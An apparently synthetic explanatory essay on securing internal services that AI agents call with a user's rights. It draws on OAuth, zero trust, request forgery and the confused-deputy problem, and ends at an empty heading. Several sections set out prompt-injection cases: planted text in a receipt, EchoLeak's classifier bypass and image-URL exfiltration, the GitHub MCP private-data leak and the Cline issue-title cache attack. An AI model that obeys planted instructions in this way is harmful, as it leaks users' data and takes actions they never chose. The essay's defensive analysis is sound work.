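# Should services called by AI agents on behalf of authenticated users be secured as public endpoints?

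## What it means to treat a service as public or internal

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and make calls to other systems to carry out a user's task. Companies now connect agents to the services that run their business, such as payroll, customer records or expenses, and let them act with the rights of the logged-in employee. Engineers built those services for callers they knew, usually other programs in the same company. They disagree about what has to change when agents call these services too, particularly whether the services now need the same defences as those exposed to the open internet.

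### Agents and tool calls

Curity, which sells identity software, uses a restaurant booking to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. When a user asks for a table, a chatbot lists the steps for booking one, while an agent finds the restaurant and places the booking.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. In the loop, the agent program sends the language model its context, which includes the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The program then calls the tool indicated by the model's output and may add the result to the context for another round. This continues until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. A result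 from outside the company can therefore enter the same context as the user's instructions.

Each request from the agent to a system outside the model is a tool call and carries an operation and its arguments. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for a gateway that checks such calls, describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". Tool calls can read data as well as change it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) include any request through a model that causes an outside system to retrieve, compute, change or transmit something. They cite a study that found 177,436 tools, created by developers between November 2024 and February 2026, in public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

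Suppose a company's expenses service offers four operations: read claims, submit a claim, approve a claim, and change the bank account that receives an employee's reimbursements. A manager can use all four to read and approve her team's claims, submit her own, and change the account that receives her own reimbursements. She asks an agent to file twelve receipts from her mailbox. Eleven come from her own records, but someone outside the company emailed the twelfth and so controlled its contents. To file the receipts, the agent needs to submit twelve claims and perhaps read earlier ones to avoid duplicates. It has no reason to approve a claim or change a bank account, though the manager has the right to do both.

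### Authentication, authorization and the access token

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform a particular operation on a particular object. When the manager logs in, the company's login system authenticates her. Authorization determines which claims she may approve, such as those from her team but, in most companies, not her own. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for the request it is making.

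The manager could let the agent call the expenses service by giving it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most of the proposals for agents build on, lists the problems with sharing a password this way. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gains access to far more than it needs, and the user cannot limit how long the access lasts. She also cannot cut off one application without changing the password, which cuts off all the others, and a break-in at any of them exposes everything the password protects.

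OAuth puts an access token in the password's place. The token is a string that stands for particular permissions, called scopes, and for a limited lifetime. Hardt's illustration is a user who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without telling it her password. Four parties take part, and each has a counterpart in the expenses example:

- The user, whom Hardt calls the resource owner, can grant access. Here she is the manager.
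- The client is the application that makes requests with her authorization, in this case the agent.
- The authorization server authenticates the user, obtains her agreement and issues tokens. The company's login system plays this part.
- The service, or resource server, holds the data and accepts tokens. This is the expenses service.

The agent first asks for authorization, usually by sending the manager to the authorization server, where she logs in and agrees without her password passing through the agent. The agent receives a grant, a credential that represents her agreement, and exchanges it at the authorization server for an access token. From then on, it presents the token to the expenses service, which validates the token before responding.

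Auth0, another identity vendor, describes the same process for agents that call a company's own services. The user logs in, Auth0 issues the token, and only then does the agent make its tool calls, so the token records permissions that the manager granted before the agent had chosen any particular request. Kasselman and colleagues add a rule for agents: the language model must never have access to the credentials. The surrounding program attaches them instead, so that nobody can use a cleverly worded document to make the model reveal them.

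### Two meanings of "public"

Engineers use "public" for two properties that are easy to confuse. One is exposure, meaning who can reach the service. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, classify APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of operations that services offer to other programs) by exposure. Public APIs face customers and other outsiders, private APIs link systems within one enterprise, and partner APIs fall in between. By this measure the expenses service is private, because nobody on the internet can connect to it.

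The other property is what engineers assume about callers when they design a service's defences. Here, a public endpoint means a service address that engineers defend as though any caller may be hostile, whether or not it is reachable from the internet.

A service can be secured as a public endpoint without being exposed to the internet. Google Cloud's account of its BeyondProd architecture, last updated in May 2024, describes storage services deep inside Google's network that users never connect to directly. Before returning data, such a service verifies the calling program's certificate and checks that the program may call it on a user's behalf, that the accompanying ticket (a short-lived, tamper-proof credential that names the user) is valid, and that the user may see the data. Google also protects the edge of its network, largely to absorb denial-of-service attacks. A company could likewise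 secure its expenses service as a public endpoint while keeping it on a private network.

What such a defence involves is fairly settled. Chandramouli and Butcher give a long catalogue of controls, and the ones that operate on each request would look like this in the expenses service:

- The service authenticates every request, and authenticates both the program that sent it and the user behind it. It verifies the signature on each token and rejects expired ones.
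- It checks rights per object. A right to approve claims in general does not settle whether this manager may approve this claim, and some fields within a claim may need a check of their own.
- It validates input. An amount must be a positive number below some ceiling, and text that fits the required format may still contain an attack, such as a fragment of database code in the field for a name.
- It limits rates for each user over short periods. A single ceiling on total traffic would let one busy caller crowd out the rest.
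- It reveals little in its errors. If the reply is "permission denied" for claims that exist and "not found" for claims that don't, a stranger can work out which claim numbers are in use. Chandramouli and Butcher accordingly want the service to authenticate and authorize before it runs any validation specific to the business.
- It logs each request with at least the time, the client, the endpoint and the outcome.

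Chandramouli and Butcher recommend the same controls for internal APIs, following the principle of zero trust, under which a caller isn't trusted because of its position on the network. A company that had followed their advice would have most of a public endpoint's defences in place before it introduced agents. The dispute matters in practice because many internal services weren't built that way.

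### How companies build internal services

The traditional design puts a firewall around the company's network and trusts everything inside it. Chandramouli and Butcher write that in older systems of this kind "access is authorization", meaning that a program that can reach the service may use it. Some internal services are also makeshift ones that engineers set up for testing or to solve a temporary problem, and these never go through a security review.

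Several compromises lie between that design and full checking on every request. Barabanov and Makrushin (2020), in *Authentication and authorization in microservice-based systems*, surveyed them for applications that consist of many small services. In the simplest, a gateway at the edge makes all authorization decisions for the services behind it. In another, the gateway passes the user's token to a first service, which reads the user's identity from it and sends a plain user ID or role to the next. The receiving service cannot verify what it gets, so a faulty or hijacked caller can put any user ID or role in the request. Barabanov and Makrushin consider this approach suitable only for a highly trusted environment, where trusted teams write every service to secure standards.

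Suppose the expenses service works like that. So far, only the company's web application has called it. The application shows an "approve" button to managers, and only beside claims from their own teams. When a manager clicks it, the application sends the operation with her user ID, and the service carries it out. The rule against approving one's own claim exists only in the web application, so a program that calls the service directly, as an agent would, bypasses it.

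It is hard to say how typical this is. Barabanov and Makrushin reported in 2020 that few teams still relied on the network alone as their main protection, and that most checked authorization both at the edge and in the services themselves. Yet INNOQ's *Updating OWASP's Microservice Security Cheat Sheet* (2025), a consultancy's proposed revision of a widely used security guide, still describes trusting unverified user IDs in web addresses and message headers as an easy mistake to make. It rejects the usual excuse, "But it's internal", on the grounds that internal never was a security boundary. Both judgements are based on literature and professional experience, not a census of running systems.

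### Three candidate answers

One answer is to secure a service as a public endpoint from the day an agent can call it. In *Your Internal API Became a Public API the Day an Agent Called*, Pan (2026) argues that "internal" only ever described who the callers were. The owners of an internal service can name everyone who uses it and message them before changing anything, but they cannot notify an agent. Pan's reasons concern maintenance, though, not hostile callers. An agent may come to depend on any detail of a response, even the wording of a status message, and when that detail changes, the agent tends to improvise where an ordinary program would visibly fail. Pan therefore recommends written contracts, version numbers and notice periods.

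*AI Agents Security*, an undated post on a software developer's blog, gives the security argument for the same answer. It argues that a company should treat even an agent it built itself as an untrusted outsider with exactly the access of the user it represents. If a customer persuades a shop's agent to look up a neighbour's orders, the attempt should fail just as it would if the customer had edited the user ID in a web address. Likewise, the expenses service should allow the agent to make exactly the calls the manager could make herself.

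A different group would keep the service internal and focus on delegation, so that the agent calls under its own identity, on behalf of a named user, with only the rights that user has delegated. Its literature deals with identity and very little with network exposure. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) starts from the observation that an agent calling a service is fundamentally a client application, so the usual principles of authentication and authorization apply. For the same reason, Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, propose no new protocol in their draft. They treat the agent as another running program that needs an identifier and credentials, and they want the user's identity included in both the request and the audit record. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, attributes the problem to "an assembly gap",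 meaning that the standards exist but nobody had fitted them together. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own successor. On this view, the expenses service should check what the manager delegated to this agent, which may be much less than she could do herself.

The remaining answer is that agent calls are a separate class and need checks that neither internal nor public services have had. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace the difference to how calls are chosen. In conventional systems, programmers fix in code which service calls which. An agent chooses its sequence of calls as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with outside material, and permission for one sequence does not necessarily cover another that serves the same goal. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable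 authorization for autonomous AI agents*, hold that authentication and delegation may both be necessary and still fail to establish that a specific request is authorized. On this view, the expenses service would need some evidence that a call is part of the task of filing twelve receipts.

This position has much in common with the case for delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), for instance, insists that agents have a distinct identity and impersonate neither users nor conventional services, and Kasselman and colleagues would probably agree. The two positions differ on what the service should do once it knows that an agent is calling. Curity suggests a marker in the access token that identifies the client as an AI agent, so that the service can apply stricter rules to it. The service could then accept a request to change the manager's bank account immediately if it came from the web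 application, but wait for her to confirm it if it came from her agent.

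## Whether an agent removes the boundary between internal and external callers

The security case for treating the expenses service as a public endpoint rests on a chain of claims about its callers:

1. The owners of an internal service rely on its callers being fixed code that colleagues have reviewed.
2. An agent composes its calls as it runs, from text.
3. Some of that text comes from people outside the company.
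4. A valid login establishes who the user is. It doesn't establish where the instruction for a particular call came from.
5. An outsider can therefore shape calls that reach the service with the standing of an internal user.

Each premise holds for many agents, but each is open to an objection that narrows it. The narrowed premises support a weaker conclusion than "the service is now public".

### Reviewed code and zero trust

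The company's web application fits the first premise because every call it can make appears in its source code. A reviewer could confirm that it never shows a manager an "approve" button beside her own claim, and the service's owners could then skip checking for self-approval. Google applies the same idea much more strictly. Under its BeyondProd architecture, as Google Cloud describes it, a service's trust in a caller depends partly on where the caller's code came from. Before a program can run, an automated check confirms that a second engineer reviewed each change and that dedicated machines built the result. An agent program could pass these checks too, but its reviewers would have approved the loop that calls the language model, not the resulting service calls, which don't exist until the program runs.

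A reader who knows zero trust may object that this argument criticizes a design companies should have abandoned years ago. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's general account of the principle, already gave internal callers no special trust, so an outsider can't gain any by calling through an agent.

The objection is right about the network, and a company that had followed the advice would have fixed the worst flaws in the expenses service. The service would verify the manager's identity for itself and refuse to let her approve her own claim. However, Rose and colleagues rely on evidence about the user, the device and the program instead of network location, and all of that evidence is still valid when the manager's agent follows an instruction hidden in a receipt. They acknowledge a similar limit for stolen credentials, since an attacker with a human resources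 employee's credentials and company computer may still be able to read the employee database. They also describe a problem close to the agent one in a passage on software that administers security systems, where they warn that an attacker might trick such a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf, but they offer no remedy there.

Two parts of zero trust could still help, least privilege and monitoring. Least privilege could help if the company applies it to each task and not just to each employee, as the advocates of delegation want. For monitoring, Rose and colleagues suggest that a system can refuse requests that depart from an account's normal behaviour. Agents make this harder because their normal behaviour varies so much. According to Pan, in *Agent Traffic Is Not Human Traffic* (2026), a single task can produce ten to twenty calls within a few seconds, and monitoring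 that doesn't allow for such bursts will flag every legitimate workflow. If the company loosens the monitoring, it may well miss one change of bank details after twelve claims.

### Calls composed from outsiders' text

Ordinary programs also build requests out of text. When the manager types an amount into the web application, her text fills a field that a programmer provided, and the program's code determines which operation to request. With an agent, the model's output can determine both the operation and the values sent with it. Zhou and Zhang add that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, since the agent may learn which resource it needs only after seeing intermediate results. In those cases, nobody can review a full list of its calls in advance.

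How far an agent removes the boundary depends partly on how the company builds it. In the receipt agent, for example, the model could only extract the date, amount and vendor from each receipt, while fixed code submits the claim. An outsider could then falsify an amount but couldn't get the agent to touch the bank account. For an agent this narrow, conventional input validation provides much of the protection needed. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of security risks, recommends treating the model "as any other user" and validating whatever it sends to backend functions. One of its examples is a database query written by a model, which can carry an attack just as a stranger's input can. The second premise applies fully only where the model has a choice of operations.

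The third premise also has exceptions. Outsiders can't influence an agent that reads only tables maintained by the company's own staff, unless they first deceive or compromise a staff member. Such agents are probably less common than they sound, because internal systems are full of text that outsiders wrote, such as emails in a manager's mailbox, support tickets and invoices. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a possible source of hostile instructions. A permission check determines whether the agent may read the inbox, but doesn't protect it from instructions in the emails.

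Companies can also screen what the agent reads for attacks. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a paper on agents that operate web browsers, argues that defences based on detection typically make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule out any class of attack. It argues that even very small failure rates are unacceptable when the agent has access to email, banking or a company's business software. That is stricter than the standard companies apply to most other defences, but an attacker who can send receipts can send a great many, so a filter that misses one in a thousand would not protect the service for long.

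### Request forgery, the browser's version of the problem

One objection to the fourth premise is that logins never showed where an instruction came from. For decades, web browsers have run code written by outsiders while the user was logged in to other sites, and engineers have found ways to make this reasonably safe.

The attack they had to stop is cross-site request forgery. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, uses a bank transfer as its example, but the same attack could work against the expenses service. The manager has logged in, so her browser holds a session cookie, a small piece of data that it attaches to requests to the service. She then opens an outsider's web page. The page contains an invisible form addressed to the expenses service, with the outsider's bank account filled in, and a script that submits the form at once. Her browser sends the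 request, possibly with her cookie. If the service checks only the cookie, it treats the request as the manager's and replaces her bank details with the outsider's.

A private network doesn't prevent this. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) explains that an outsider's page can use the browser of someone behind a firewall to send requests to machines the outsider couldn't reach directly. Outsiders were therefore influencing calls that services treated as internal long before language models. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2013) attributes the problem to ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to whatever a program does without the program specifying which right each request uses. The browser sends the cookie with the request no matter who wrote the form, which makes the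 browser a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone not entitled to it.

MDN describes several defences:

- The service embeds an unpredictable value, called a CSRF token, in each page it serves, and accepts a request only if the right value comes back with it. An outsider's form doesn't contain the value.
- The browser adds a header that identifies whether the request came from the service's own pages or from another site, and the service rejects the latter.
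- The service accepts changes only in a format that a plain web form cannot produce. By default, browsers block such requests when they come from another site's page.
- The service marks its cookie so that the browser leaves it out of most requests that start on other sites. MDN recommends this only as a supplement, partly because it treats all of a site's subdomains as one.

These defences work because a forged request starts on a page that doesn't belong to the service, but an agent can send its request from the service's own page. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents operating a browser in which the user was already logged in. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a web page. A note planted on that page led the agent to a second site, where it pressed the genuine approval button and gave a third party access to the user's account. A CSRF token would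 not have prevented this, because the agent submitted the service's own form with the right token in it. The unauthorized action went through in all 73 attack runs without a defence, and in none of the 92 runs where Hossen replaced the note with harmless text. The test server didn't ask for a second confirmation at approval, so a service that requires one may be better protected.

An agent that calls the expenses service without a browser has no cookie for an outsider's page to exploit, so request forgery in the strict sense is impossible. A similar risk remains, however, because the agent program attaches the manager's access token to whichever call the model's output specifies, and the request is again genuine in every respect that the browser defences examine.

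### Why agents have no same-origin rule

An outsider who could read the service's pages could copy the CSRF token. Valsorda's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* says the token turns a forgery problem into a leak problem. The same-origin policy, probably the most important security rule in web browsers, prevents that leak.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same-origin policy works. Two addresses share an origin only if their scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number all match. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page it runs on, and each piece of data with the origin of the page it belongs to. When a script asks for data, the browser refuses if the two labels differ. The policy restricts only automatic transfers, so people may still copy text from one site to another by hand.

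An agent moves text between sites automatically, and nothing compares labels. Whatever it reads on one site stays in its history, mixed with the user's instructions and the contents of other sites, when it moves on to the next. Wang and colleagues tested five browsers with built-in agents. In each run, the agent first handled private data on one page, such as an HR portal, and then did an unrelated task on a second page where the researchers had planted an instruction to disclose that data. The leak rates varied widely with the second page. With hand-written attacks on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4, the agent copied out exactly the targeted data in 3 to 42 per cent of runs on imitation Reddit pages, depending on the kind of data, and in 81 to 100 per cent on imitation Google Forms. The researchers saw no leaks when they removed the planted text.

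An agent is riskier than a forged request in one respect, because it reads the service's reply and may be able to send it somewhere else. When an outsider forges a request from a web page, the same-origin policy keeps that page from reading the reply.

Wang and colleagues built a same-origin rule for agents in a system called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes, and asks the user for approval when a label doesn't match the destination. It reduced violations to zero on their tests and added 2 to 6 per cent to running time. With the twelve receipts, though, the whole task is to move data from the mailbox to the expenses service, so every receipt would trigger a request for approval. The requests for the eleven legitimate receipts would look just like the request for the twelfth, and a manager who has approved eleven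 is unlikely to study the next one closely.

Google's Chrome team has tried a looser rule, since agents have to work across websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that never sees web content and decides which origins are relevant to each task. It keeps one list of origins that the agent may read and another of those where it may also click and type. Chrome's first version was simpler and tracked only the second list. A rule like this would keep the receipt agent out of the payroll system. It would not stop text in the twelfth receipt from sending the agent to the page for changing bank details, because the mailbox and the expenses service both belong on the lists. The rule separates sites, but the agent needs a separation between the manager's request and the receipt's text, which the browser does not label.

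### How far the user's rights limit the harm

Even if an outsider can shape an agent's call, the call still carries the rights of one particular user, and a service that enforces those rights will refuse anything she couldn't do herself. This is the best reason not to worry much about agents, and for some users it's a good one. If an employee can only read her own payslips and submit her own claims, an outsider can do little harm through her agent. The outsider might obtain a payslip, or cause a false claim that a manager then has to approve.

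Other users have such wide rights that the limit hardly matters. The manager can approve her team's claims, a clerk in the accounts department may be able to change anyone's bank details, and an administrator can do more or less anything. In an essay on agent traffic, Pan describes an agent under an outsider's control as "an inside attacker with the user's full scope". Pan argues that rights over a whole workspace are fine in a user interface, where a person chooses each action, but that when an agent has the same rights, a single planted document can cause a deletion the user never intended. Companies often give employees wider rights than their daily work requires and rely on them to use those rights sensibly, but an agent can use the same rights without the employee's judgement.

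Even a low limit holds only if the service enforces it. If only the web application stops a manager from approving her own claim, an outsider who steers her agent could have the agent approve the claim, even though she isn't allowed to.

An agent can also use a user's rights to make changes that last after the task ends. In Hossen's tests, the agents either approved a third party's access to an account or registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Users may well have the right to do both.

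A limit on each service also doesn't account for combinations of actions. Many people are allowed to read staff records in an HR portal and to post on a public forum, and only the two together amount to a leak. Neither service can detect it, because each handles only one of the two actions. The limit also applies per user, so it does not cap the total harm if the outsider emails the same receipt to every employee.

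### Public for maintenance, public for security

The slogan that an internal API becomes public when an agent calls it comes from Pan's May 2026 essay, which is about maintenance, though the slogan is easy to read as a summary of the security argument. Pan's argument is based on Hyrum's law, which says that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation promises. An agent adds a further difficulty because it may work from an old copy of the service's description and keep sending arguments the service no longer accepts.

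It is debatable how far this makes the service "public". Pan's central point is that nobody can contact the agent, but when the agent belongs to the same company, the service's owners can ask the team that runs it to refresh its copy of the description. That helps with announced changes to documented fields, but less with undocumented details, because neither the owners nor that team knows which of them the model has been relying on.

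Either argument can apply without the other. An agent that reads only text written by the company's staff is free of outside influence but still has all the maintenance problems Pan describes. An expenses service with a written contract, version numbers and a year's notice of every change would meet Pan's recommendations in full, but it would still change the manager's bank account if a planted instruction led her agent to request it. The remedies can also conflict. In an essay on agent traffic, Pan recommends errors detailed enough for an agent to work out what to do next, while the usual advice for public endpoints is to reveal little to a caller who may be hostile. Designers can reconcile the two by having the service give the detail only after it has authorized the request.

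### What remains of the boundary

The security argument shows that once an agent that can choose among operations reads text written by outsiders, the owners of the expenses service can no longer infer who chose an authenticated request. Previously, they could infer that either the manager or a reviewed program had chosen it, at least where they had dealt with request forgery. They relied on that inference whenever they left out a check because no legitimate caller would make such a request. With the agent, the manager may have wanted the request, or text in the twelfth receipt may have prompted it, and her login is valid in both cases.

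The service still has a known user, so it can look up which claims this manager may approve, which it couldn't do for an anonymous visitor. If something goes wrong, the company can ask her whether she wanted the action taken.

An internal service can also have a known client, provided that the agent calls under its own identity rather than the manager's. The company chose the agent and can decide which operations to offer it, withdraw its credentials or require a person to confirm certain requests. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers or general internet users, so an internal service has options that a truly public one lacks.

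The network stays private, so an outsider still cannot connect to the expenses service to try out claim numbers or flood it with traffic. The outsider can only place text where an agent is likely to read it and hope that the agent acts on it. This is a much weaker position than being able to call a public endpoint directly. But keeping outsiders off the network doesn't prevent this attack, because the call comes from the manager's own agent, which the service is meant to accept.

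## How planted text turns an agent into a confused deputy

If text in the twelfth receipt leads the manager's agent to change her bank account, the agent is a confused deputy, just as the browser is in request forgery. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

### Hardy's compiler

The company was Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The loss came about in five steps:

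1. Tymshare's engineers kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. They wanted to know which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file there, called STAT.
2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
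4. A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer had learned the name of the billing file and entered that.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The compiler held the licence, so the operating system agreed, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, but it should have checked whether the customer could, because the customer had chosen the file.

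Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject output files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could reject BILL by name, but someone would then have to add a check for each new sensitive file.

Narrowing the licence to STAT would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have wiped out the statistics by naming STAT as the output file, and Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, changes the story so that the compiler updates the billing file to record processor time. In that version, the compiler would break without the right to write to the billing file.

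According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to indicate which one a request relied on. Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program choose between the two. If the compiler chose the customer's authority before opening the output file, the request for BILL would fail. But some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were also already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

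### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is a clear example of "ambient authority", though Hardy doesn't use the term. A program with ambient authority names the object it wants, and the system grants the request if any right the program holds covers that object. Anyone who can get a name into the program's request can therefore choose which object the program uses its rights on.

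A capability is a reference to one object that also carries permission to use it in a certain way, and a program cannot construct one just from knowing the object's name. In Hardy's solution, the engineers give the compiler a capability for STAT, which it uses to write statistics, and the customer gives it a capability for the output file, which it uses to write debugging output. A customer who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one, so nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden names.

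Unix-like systems do something similar when a user redirects a program's output to a file. The command shell opens the file with the user's rights and passes the open file to the program. The user therefore can't use a more privileged program to write to a file she couldn't open herself.

Most company services take requests that identify an item by name or number. A request to the expenses service, for example, contains a claim number, and the service checks whether the caller may act on that claim. It does not require the caller to say whose purpose the request serves.

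### Two kinds of confused agent

Suppose the company runs one expenses assistant for all its staff, under an account with enough rights to serve any of them. An employee who isn't a manager asks the assistant to approve his own claim.

Suppose instead that the manager has her own agent with exactly her rights, and that the twelfth receipt contains an instruction to replace her bank details. The table lists each party's rights as a set.

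| | Shared assistant | Manager's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's rights | {read any claim, submit any claim, approve any claim, change any bank account} | {read team's claims, submit own claims, approve team's claims, change own bank account} |
| User's rights | {read own claims, submit own claims, change own bank account} | Same set as the agent's |
| Source of the instruction | The employee | An outsider, whose rights are {} |
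| Request | Approve the employee's claim | Change the manager's bank account |
| Check against the agent's rights | Allows it | Allows it |
| Check against the user's rights | Refuses it | Allows it |

A per-user permission check solves the problem with the shared assistant. The service allows only requests that both the agent and the employee have the right to make, so it refuses to approve a claim for an employee who lacks that right. The situation closely resembles Hardy's, since in both a less privileged person chooses the target for a more privileged program. The check works only if the service receives the employee's identity in a form it can verify, which a shared account alone doesn't provide.

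The same check doesn't protect the manager, because she is allowed to change her own bank account. Checking the outsider's rights would give the correct answer, but the service has no information that an outsider is involved. Surapani and colleagues describe this as content borrowing the user's authority. They argue that to decide whether to allow a call, the service needs both a record of who delegated authority to whom and a separate record of where content came from. An ordinary permission check uses only the delegation record, in which the outsider never appears. The audit log also omits the outsider. In *Otto Support*, an account of such attacks by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, every log entry has the user's name on it.

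The two problems can also occur together, when an outsider's text steers a shared assistant while it works for some employee. A per-user check then limits the damage to whatever that employee could have done. (Engineers also use "confused deputy" for an attack on the consent step of some MCP tool servers, which doesn't need planted text.)

### EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP server

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. Two disclosures from 2025 show that agents with exactly the same rights as their users can leak those users' private data.

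Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and describe it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked about a related subject, so she never had to open it. The researchers had made retrieval likely by covering many subjects in the email, such as leave and onboarding. Copilot then followed the instructions in it. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, but the researchers got past it by phrasing them as if for a human reader and never mentioning an AI.

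Copilot used only the employee's right to read her organisation's material. The instructions led it to put the most sensitive item it could find into the address of an image in its answer. Her browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's page was allowed to contact. The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the conversation and the documents Copilot had fetched, but nothing outside it.

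Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Customers therefore didn't have to install anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

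The fix didn't end attacks of this kind on Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another way to steal emails, meeting details, login codes and files through it. This one required the victim to click a link, but The Next Web explains that filters for suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag the link because it led to Microsoft's own domain.

The GitHub case involves a tool server instead of a finished product. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with everything in a user's account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then planted instructions in an issue in the public repository. The user then asked an agent running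 Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues.

The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one, including the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The attack needed no bug in the server. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach the private data because it was using the user's account. The application, Claude Desktop, asks users by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs writes that many choose to allow every call and stop watching.

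This was a demonstration with no real victims. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub alone couldn't solve the problem by patching its server. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs and suggests a rule that allows only one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block any legitimate task that involves two repositories. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls to public repositories and blocking those that contain exposed credentials. GitHub warns that the scan won't stop leaks of other kinds of data, which would include the salary in this demonstration.

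Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the leak to a "lethal trifecta": an agent's access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and ability to send information out. EchoLeak fits this description too. But the trifecta explains only data theft. An agent can change the manager's bank account without being able to send information out, so removing that ability would not protect her reimbursements.

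### A compromised release of Cline

A case from early 2026 involving Cline, an open-source coding tool, affected real users. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added an agent to sort the issues that people filed on GitHub. The security researcher adnanthekhan found in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could steer this agent through an issue's title.

The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, but they let the agent run commands. On GitHub, any automated job on a project's main branch can write to a cache that other jobs read, even if the job doesn't need it. A stranger could therefore get the agent to plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly release job to load them, and steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The agent's access to the cache was ambient authority, much like the compiler's licence. It came from where the agent ran,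 so restricting the token didn't affect it.

On 17 February 2026, an unknown party used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated agent program that isn't itself malicious. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. By then people had downloaded the altered one about 4,000 times, according to a blog post relayed in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

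That post attributes the credential theft to an injected issue title. The researcher who found the flaw is more cautious. Cline's release jobs showed signs of a poisoned cache, and the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but nobody has established that the attacker used it.

Cline could have prevented the altered release. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January but got no useful response before publishing it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. The unknown party used that token eight days later.

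Cline's agent resembles the shared assistant more than the manager's agent, even though no employee had asked it to do anything. The person who wrote the issue title was in effect its user, and the agent could do far more than that person. Limiting the agent to what a stranger is allowed to do would have blocked the route through the cache.

Criminals are also trying prompt injection elsewhere. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack agents.

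### How often injection succeeds

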